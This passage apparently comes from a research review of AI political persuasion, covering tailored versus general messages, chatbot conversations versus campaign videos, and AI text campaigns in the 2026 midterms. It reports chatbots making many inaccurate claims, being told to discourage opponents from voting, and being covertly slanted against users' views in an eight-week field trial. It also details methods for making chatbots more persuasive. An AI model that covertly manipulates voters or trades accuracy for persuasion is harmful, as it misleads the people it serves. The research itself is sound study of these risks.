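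The choice of comparison message alone can reverse a study's conclusion about tailoring. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to the right traits had an effect 55% larger than messages tailored to the wrong ones, but 22% smaller than the general message. On NATO, the correctly tailored message was almost six times as effective as the mismatched one and a third less effective than the general one. Had the experiment tested only matched and mismatched messages, tailoring would have seemed impressively successful. The personality studies by Simchon and colleagues, the first two experiments by Matz and colleagues, and the 2017 test of beauty adverts on Facebook all compared matched messages with mismatched ones, not with a general message.

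A random advert is also easier to beat than the best one. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) found that campaigns' own adverts varied in how persuasive they were. With that much variation, the best of five adverts would be about 60% more persuasive than the average. Showing everyone that advert would work better than matching that improved on a random advert by 50%. Hackenburg and Margetts call GPT-4's general message the "best message", but nobody had tested it against alternatives. A campaign that had GPT-4 write ten general messages and tested them would probably have found one better than the message in the experiment, which would have made tailoring look even worse.

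Ratings are also a poor guide to whether opinions change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied the style of a chatbot that asked for donations to charity. The style changed how much people trusted the chatbot but did not consistently change how much they gave. Simchon and colleagues defend their ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which the correlation between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions was 0.41. At that correlation, ratings would account for only about a sixth of the variation, so a gain of a few hundredths of a point in ratings is poor evidence that votes would change.

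Teeny and Matz may be right that the disagreement comes from the choice of traits, but the experiments that favour personality also used easier comparisons and weaker measures, so nobody can tell how much the traits contributed. A fair test would tailor one set of messages by personality and another by demographics, and compare both with the same tested general message. Tappin and colleagues' trial provides some evidence against Teeny and Matz's explanation, because its traits included moral values, which Matz and colleagues also used for tailoring, and adding them to other traits produced no gain.

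GPT-4 may also have represented different groups' opinions poorly. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation of nine language models on 22 American demographic groups, in which no model accurately reproduced the groups' opinions. They add that training on human feedback can push a model towards the most common view within a group. The model might then write to Democrats as though they all thought alike, which some readers would find stereotyped or off-putting. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) examines how models change their language and rhetoric when given a reader's demographic group, and warns that the resulting text may contain stereotypes. It does not measure whether the text persuades anyone.

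This last explanation best accounts for why Tappin and colleagues succeeded and GPT-4 failed. Tappin and colleagues' software had a record of how thousands of people had reacted to each advert, while GPT-4 had to predict reactions without one. Political professionals also predict reactions badly, as Broockman and colleagues found. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff mistake what appeals to them for what appeals to voters who are older or less political than they are. Matz and colleagues had expected a language model to avoid this bias. Even if it does, it may still fail to predict what a 60-year-old independent thinks about sanctions on China.

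The trials also covered different issues, and the gain Tappin and colleagues found from matching messages to people varied greatly between two of them. Matching may have helped with immigration because people care about different aspects of it, while the case for NATO may rest on one or two points that persuade nearly everyone. This is a guess, since so few issues have been tested. Knowing whether it is right would help a campaign save its testing budget for the issues on which voters' reactions differ.

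If matching works because campaigns measure how voters react to adverts, a language model adds less than people who fear mass tailoring assume. Campaigns could already use ordinary machine learning to match tested adverts to voters before ChatGPT existed. A language model can produce more adverts to choose from, but testing them takes more participants, and more still if the campaign wants to know how each group of voters reacts.

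### Whether newer models would do better

All of these experiments with AI-written text used models that are now old. The main evidence on whether better models write more persuasive messages comes from *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), in which 24 language models wrote 720 general messages on ten American policy issues. In April and May 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,982 people, some of whom first read one of these messages or one written by a human researcher. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

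Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Each doubling of a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values set during training), added about 0.9 points. Going from 150 billion parameters to 300 billion therefore added no more than going from 7 billion to 14 billion, though it requires vastly more computing. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced models tested, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model significantly outperformed the human writers.

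Hackenburg and colleagues investigated why model size affected persuasion by scoring the messages on length, readability, and moral and emotional language. None of these predicted how persuasive a model was. The only reliable predictor was whether its messages were coherent, stayed on the subject and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed at this, and once the researchers accounted for these failures, size no longer had a significant effect. The two most advanced models already had perfect scores on this measure, so the researchers expected larger models to be little more persuasive.

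That forecast considers only model size, and developers can improve a model in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues did not train any of their models to persuade, and they note that doing so could raise the ceiling. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that further training allowed a smaller model to match or beat a much larger one. A newer model might also find better evidence for its arguments, which a score for coherence and staying on the subject would not measure.

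The same experiment gives a reason to keep testing general messages. After accounting for the issue and the model, the messages' effects still had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Some of that variation must come from weak models that sometimes wrote nonsense, so good models' messages would vary less. But GPT-4's tailoring could plausibly have added at most 0.9 points in Hackenburg and Margetts's trial. If good models' messages vary even half as much as the full set did, a campaign would gain more by having a model write several general messages and finding the best one than by having GPT-4 tailor a message to each voter.

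Tailoring may still be improving even if general messages are seeing diminishing returns. Simchon and colleagues checked how well each model had followed the instruction to write for high or low openness. GPT-3's two sets of adverts differed by only 0.07 standard deviations on their measure of openness, while those from ChatGPT, the more capable model, differed by 0.51. ChatGPT's matched adverts also had the larger effect on ratings. Newer models may be better still at fitting a message to a reader. If so, and if general messages have stopped getting more persuasive, tailoring could become more valuable than it was with GPT-4.

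Research published in 2026 does not show whether this has happened. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), participants read AI-written arguments on ten political topics. The experiment compared models at different stages of training, but all of them personalized their arguments, and the only general texts were the neutral ones given to the control group. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of personalization from the effect of reading any argument. The paper treats the value of personalization as settled, citing an experiment in which GPT-4 debated people instead of sending them a single message.

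*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports in its title that adapting a message to its context can make it more persuasive. Counterspeech is a reply meant to push back against harmful posts, and it can be fitted to the discussion without using any data about a voter. The result is encouraging for systems that respond to what someone has just written, but less relevant to a leaflet or an advert.

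Reviews of the field also differ. *Sensed but Not Told* cites both the positive findings and large studies in which tailoring added little over good general instructions. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* describes the doubts about AI microtargeting as based on early evidence, and more recent findings as stronger.

Nobody appears to have repeated Hackenburg and Margetts's comparison with a 2026 model, so the conclusion that AI-written tailored messages do no better than general ones is based on GPT-4 as used in 2023 and 2024. The evidence for small gains from matching messages to personality comes from GPT-3 and early versions of ChatGPT, and the evidence for diminishing returns to model size comes from models no newer than Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The experiments with finished adverts did not depend on a language model, so their results are not out of date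 in the same way.

How much newer models could gain from tailoring depends on why GPT-4's tailoring failed. If the most convincing case for a policy is much the same for every reader, a better model will improve the general message along with the tailored one, and the gap between them will stay small. If GPT-4 failed because it misjudged what different groups believe, a model that understands them better could succeed. A developer or campaign could also train a model on records of which messages had persuaded which people, the information that Tappin and colleagues' software had, but it would first have to collect those records.

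## Are conversations with AI more persuasive than adverts?

GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its general ones, but both were short texts that people read once. A chatbot can answer objections and keep adding arguments for as long as the person keeps talking to it. A campaign considering a chatbot would want to know how persuasive it is compared with the advert it would replace.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

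Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with campaign videos in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, some had a typed conversation with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched a video unrelated to politics. One of the study's two issues was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. On that issue, the campaign video raised support for eligibility by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

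The evidence on the other issue is weaker. Chatbots arguing against a $15 federal minimum wage moved opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so the researchers borrowed an estimate from an earlier study, in which an advert had moved people by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants lowered that estimate to 5.9 points, which accounts for about half of the chatbots' advantage.

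In the earlier study, which used Claude 3.5, AI and human persuasion worked about equally well. The newer models were more persuasive than the immigration video, which suggests that chatbots have become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but it did not include a video for comparison. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

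The comparison favours the chatbots in that they had more time. The chatbot wrote 614 words in the median conversation, while the video lasted a minute at most. A campaign that could hold a voter's attention for a whole conversation could show several adverts instead.

The trial also used a single video, whereas competent campaigns test several. If adverts about immigration vary as much as those in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, an advert one standard deviation better than average would be 50% more persuasive. If this video was average, the better one would move people by about 20 points, the same as the chatbots. But nobody knows how this video compared with others, and a campaign could test chatbots too.

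### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conversation itself seems to account for part of the effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared talking to a model with reading a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4o, the message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. The gap was slightly larger with GPT-4.5.

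Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear benefit from conversation, but their experiments were smaller and could easily have missed a benefit of this relative size.

The comparison was part of a much larger project. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI. The conversations covered 707 issues and used 19 models. Across conditions, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points, and the sample was large enough to estimate how much each factor added.

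| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
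| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference in persuasiveness probably comes from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI has not published the details, so nobody outside the company knows which part of that training made the later version more persuasive.

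The researchers also tried post-training. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect. A campaign could run such a small model cheaply, but it would first need tens of thousands of conversations with measured results.

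To test prompts, the researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to use facts and evidence. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and personal stories, also did worse, though human canvassers have used it with some success.

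Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, the instruction made no difference on average and lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A campaign would have to test its instructions on the model it planned to use.

### More claims, and more false ones

Among the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the most persuasive conversations tended to contain the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions. Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the models were told to use facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

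The false claims appear to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

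Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much the AI's persuasiveness depended on the volume of its writing by limiting it to human speed and length. Normally, it replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limits cut the claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12 and reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. It still moved opinion by almost 10 points, about as much as debaters who had spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them.

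Participants could not tell which claims were false. They were hardly more likely to feel lied to when most of a persuader's claims were wrong. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive, so a voter's own judgement would offer little protection against a chatbot that gets its facts wrong.

The same trials give the best comparison between AI and professional canvassers. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more. But the canvassers had to type, which limited how much they could say in ten minutes, and most of their experience came from talking to people, when they could use their face and voice. The result is good evidence about text messages and online chat, which campaigns increasingly use, but it does not show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a canvasser at the door.

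### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Nearly all of these results concern policies, but Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates during elections in three countries. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. The table shows the gap between the two chatbots' audiences after the conversations, so the effect of a single chatbot is about half of each figure.

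| Election | Participants | Gap between rival chatbots (points) | Gap without facts | Gap without personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | not tested |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

In the American trial, chatbots slightly strengthened people's support for a candidate they already preferred and had a larger effect on those who preferred the opponent, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Lin and colleagues also had a chatbot argue for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards voting yes, compared with a control group, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards voting no. There were only 99 strong opponents, so their shift could plausibly be from 6 to 24 points.

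The difference between the results for psychedelics and Trump matches Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages persuade more when people know less about the choice. The researchers gave much the same explanation for the small American effect in the published reviews of the study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

Among people who talked to the American chatbots, the share intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 points for Trump. Chatbots may be about twice as persuasive as the average presidential advert in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, which moved vote choice by 0.85 points. But the best of five such adverts would move it by about 1.4 points, as much as the pro-Trump chatbot. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and designs, and the chatbot figures have no control group.

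In these elections too, the chatbots were less persuasive when told to avoid facts. The gap between the rival chatbots' effects shrank by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. In Poland, the chatbot for the right-wing candidate Karol Nawrocki even reduced support for him among his own supporters when it had to avoid facts. A referee objected in the published reviews that the instruction also forbade critical thinking and any persuasion based on reasons. The drop may therefore be due to the limits on reasoning as well as the lack of facts.

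Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Scimex, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

### How long the effect lasts

Much of the change fades within about a month. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the American effect on candidate preference lasted more than a month, based on how closely each person's change after the conversation matched their change at the follow-up. When they compared the two groups directly, 26% of the original gap remained, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

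In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The AI's small remaining effect is evidence that people had not simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people would be unlikely to keep that up for months.

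A campaign would therefore get most from a chatbot in the last weeks before an election, when ordinary campaign contact persuades hardly anyone. The American chatbot trial ran from late August to 2 November 2024 and still found an effect on stated preferences, though the effect may have been smaller among people who took part late in the campaign.

### How much comes from tailoring

Giving a model information about the person added 0.43 points in the British experiments (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect of 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues tried adding people's initial opinions, and their reasons for them, to the prompt. They also trained models on these data together with nine facts such as age, ideology and party. None of their methods added more than a point.

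The best evidence for a larger benefit comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and party. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. The same information did not make human debaters more persuasive.

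If half of the people who debated a human ended up agreeing with their opponent, these odds ratios would put the share at about 55% for GPT-4 without personal data and 64% with it. The gain from tailoring is much bigger than in the British experiments, but also much less certain. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, and the difference between them was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the tailored version had no clear advantage over a human.

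The length of the messages may also explain part of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not persuade people by giving them a lot of information. Choosing the right argument may matter more when there is room for only one. If so, tailoring could help more in a text message than in a long chat, though the single-message experiments in the previous section give little reason to expect a large gain.

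In the Polish trial, reducing personalization cut the 9.9-point gap between the rival chatbots by 1.6 points, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 6-point decrease to an increase of almost 3 points. Lin and colleagues showed that a chatbot can persuade people without much personalization, but could not rule out that personalization helps.

All of these trials measure what a chatbot gains from having information about a person in advance. Even without it, a chatbot can respond to whatever the person writes. In the American trial, conversations in which the AI addressed the person's own arguments tended to be more persuasive, according to the researchers' reply to the reviewers. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly vary how much the chatbot did this. Conversation's advantage over a written message may come partly from this tailoring and partly from the greater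 number of words, but no trial has separated the two effects.

Unlike targeting an advert, responding to someone in conversation requires no prior data about them. A campaign without consumer data, personality scores or voting records could therefore get almost the full effect of a chatbot on people's opinions. Data would still help it choose whom to approach, and the trials suggest that opponents' views move most. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested.

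### Getting people to act

Chatbots can also get people to do something they already favour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared people who had talked to a persuasive AI about a petition with people who had talked to an AI about a non-political topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they completed the petition on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organization. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

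The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight strategies in the second it was 0.18. With so few data points, the correlations could be this low by chance even if the true relationship were fairly strong. The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods raised them by 23.7.

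Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This result comes from an exploratory analysis by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, but it fits the familiar distinction between persuasion and mobilization. A campaign would have to choose different targets for each, and it could roughly identify them from the support scores it already has.

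The evidence on tailoring may therefore not apply to mobilization. The estimate of 0.43 points concerns opinions, and nobody has measured what personal data adds to a chatbot's effect on signatures. In the Polish trial, a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski, Nawrocki's opponent, raised the stated likelihood of voting among Trzaskowski's supporters by 4.4 points with personalization and had no apparent effect without it. But personalization seemed, if anything, to make the chatbot less effective among Nawrocki's supporters, so the 4.4-point result may be due to chance.

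Money and signatures have an advantage over votes, because the campaign receives them at once. In another experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. The charity would still have had the first donation, but a voter persuaded in September may change their mind again before they vote in November, unless they can vote early.

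Evidence on turnout is much more limited. In the American trial, supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked to the rival's chatbot. Among people who had not already said they were certain to vote, the difference was 4 points for Trump supporters and 5 for Harris supporters. Lin and colleagues had also told the chatbots to discourage the other side from voting, but this had no detectable effect. The Canadian chatbots did not significantly raise turnout intentions on average.

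A visit from a canvasser raises turnout by about 1 percentage point, but researchers measured that using records of who voted. The chatbot results show only what people said, straight after a conversation, about their intention to vote. If a quarter of the increase in intention turned into votes, a chatbot would raise turnout by about half a point, roughly as much as a phone call.

### Paid and attentive participants

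Participants in all these trials had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. The British participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also had to pass a writing test first. They could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. That suggests they found the conversations interesting, though they had already set aside time for the task. In the trials against debaters, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

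Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Scimex notes, so the effects do not depend on hiding that aim. But they were talking to a researcher's chatbot, and people may trust a party's chatbot less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. A campaign that openly ran its own chatbot would have this problem from the start.

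Paying participants for their attention also affects the comparison with adverts. Participants in the immigration trial received either the whole video or a conversation of several minutes, so the chatbot wasn't at a disadvantage for taking more of their time. Outside a study, a 30-second advert can reach someone who only wants to watch the next programme, while a chatbot can't persuade anyone who doesn't reply.

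## Does the effect survive outside a paid survey?

Outside a study, people mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics, and they ignore many text messages, including those from campaigns. One large field experiment has measured how much a chatbot persuades people who are using it for their own purposes. Campaigns also used AI to text voters during the 2026 midterm elections, but the companies have reported only how many people replied, not how many votes the texts won.

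### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve with a subtler slant. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice input, and in the summer of 2026 emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000, although the study paid them. People who already used another chatbot could give the new one a document describing their preferences.

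After participants had used the service for about four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. One group of 1,422 people had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks later, in the final survey, one of these two groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

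The chatbot had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because the chatbot could raise it in response to many everyday questions.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
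|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The open conversation was about ten times as persuasive as eight weeks of hidden arguments. The estimated effect of the hidden arguments, 1 percentage point, was only just statistically significant, and weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect, so the true effect could easily be zero. If the estimate is right, a company that slanted a chatbot used by ten million voters would sway 100,000 of them. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

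The timing of the surveys favoured the open conversation, because people answered questions about it as soon as it ended, whereas they might have read the hidden arguments weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small, so nobody knows how quickly the larger effect faded. In earlier British experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, 0.14 SD would remain, still four times the hidden effect.

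### Why the hidden arguments had so little effect

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the slanted group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 40% of the slanted group had still never seen basic income mentioned, even though the study paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

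The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and it did not always argue the side it was supposed to. Only 44% of the group had at least one conversation in which it argued that side. Other political subjects would have offered fewer openings. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between the two effects. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51, as in the canvassing example, gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the instruction reached. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the average effect, but the open conversation would still have been about five times as persuasive.

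The rest of the gap is probably due to how little the chatbot said about basic income. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw the intended argument saw it in fewer than three conversations on average, so they read roughly 150 words on the subject in eight weeks.

People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more often, but their views did not change more. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message did little to persuade the people who received it, but the test is too imprecise to show that repetition makes no difference. The third of participants with the most predicted openings averaged 1.9 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.8. If every conversation had the same effect, the two groups would differ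 by only about 0.03 SD, which the trial could easily have missed.

The researchers had also run a pilot on the same service, in which a hidden instruction worked better. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. About 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, and after nine weeks the effect was too small to detect. A hidden slant can therefore persuade people who discuss the subject at length, but it is difficult to get them to do so without paying them.

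Other kinds of political messages have also done worse in the field than in surveys. During the 2024 election, Thad Kousser and colleagues tested a public information campaign meant to increase conservative Texans' trust in elections. Similar messages had worked well in survey experiments, but the campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections, according to the American Association for the Advancement of Science news release *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

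### The cost of being noticed

Participants who used the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that slanted its chatbot more strongly would persuade more people but also lose more users.

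The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People given the slanted chatbot trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs and sent about as many messages. But they were paid to use it, so the trial could not show whether real customers would leave. The differences in stated willingness were also barely statistically significant.

People found the open conversation far more biased than the hidden arguments, yet it persuaded them much more, so suspicion alone did not protect those who stayed in the conversation. Outside a study they could leave, and they would probably find a pushy chatbot less pleasant to use. Velez and colleagues had a model generate openly persuasive replies to 437 real opening messages, then used software trained on people's preferences to score them against the subtler replies the chatbot had actually given. The subtler replies scored higher in 67% of cases.

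Outsiders could also look for a slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers changed. A general bias towards one party would be easier to detect this way than a few sentences about one policy, because it would affect answers on many subjects.

### How often people bring up elections

A chatbot has its best opportunity to influence votes when the user raises the subject. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. On Velez and colleagues' service, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

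These figures understate how often people turn to chatbots just before they vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The latter share was ten times its September level. A voter persuaded that day also has no time to return to their earlier view before voting. The eight-week trial ended about a month before the election and did not test persuasion about any candidate.

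Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But for judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. A slanted chatbot, like campaign contact, would probably influence these votes more than a presidential race.

Other data show that people mostly ask AI models for information about politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages sent to AI models. About 65% sought information or an explanation, 13% involved writing and 12% involved working with documents. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses Anthropic's data, likewise found that people get information rather than recommendations from Claude, and that they seek more of it near elections.

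People who ask a chatbot only for facts can still be persuaded. Chatbots in the earlier trials persuaded people largely by giving them facts, and a chatbot could answer a question about a candidate's record accurately while leaving out whatever helps the other side.

Campaigns might influence these answers without the AI company's help by changing the sources that chatbots draw on. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study, commissioned by the Democratic-aligned public relations firm Orchestra, of how voters use chatbots to learn about candidates. The study estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 political questions a week. Velez and colleagues did not test biased sources, but they suggest that such sources could have a larger effect than their hidden instruction did.

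### What campaigns can do differently

The eight-week trial imitated a company that controls a chatbot people already use. A campaign, by contrast, would choose voters it expected to respond, and it could raise politics in its first message instead of waiting for an opening. It could also tailor its arguments to each voter. The trial's chatbot knew which side to argue and whatever users had told it about themselves, but the researchers did not test whether tailoring arguments made any difference.

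Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train a model to be persuasive. In earlier experiments, such training made small models considerably more effective. It might increase the effect of each conversation, but a company would still need an opportunity to use it, and a campaign would still need the voter to reply.

In other ways, the trial made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. People have few fixed opinions about basic income, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They conclude that a hidden slant would have little influence in ordinary use. The evidence supports this for the restrained version they tested, but it doesn't measure what microtargeting with AI could achieve.

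### Campaigns that text with AI

By the 2026 midterms, a growing number of campaigns were using AI to hold text conversations with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, ran one of them, though he told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI". The companies that provide these services give a language model campaign-approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

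Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that one provider, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026. A Republican strategist told her that a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and that the AI takes over if the voter replies. So far, AI has therefore done little to help campaigns get that first reply, the step at which they lose almost everyone.

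The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts, which supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The sender was introduced as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people had received texts and more than 10,000 had replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026).

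Another provider, Vector Political, told Javaid it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The table compares these response rates with those for the phone calls Obama's volunteers made in early 2012.

| Method | Attempts | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts, Wisconsin court race | 1.1 million people | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| AI texts, Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
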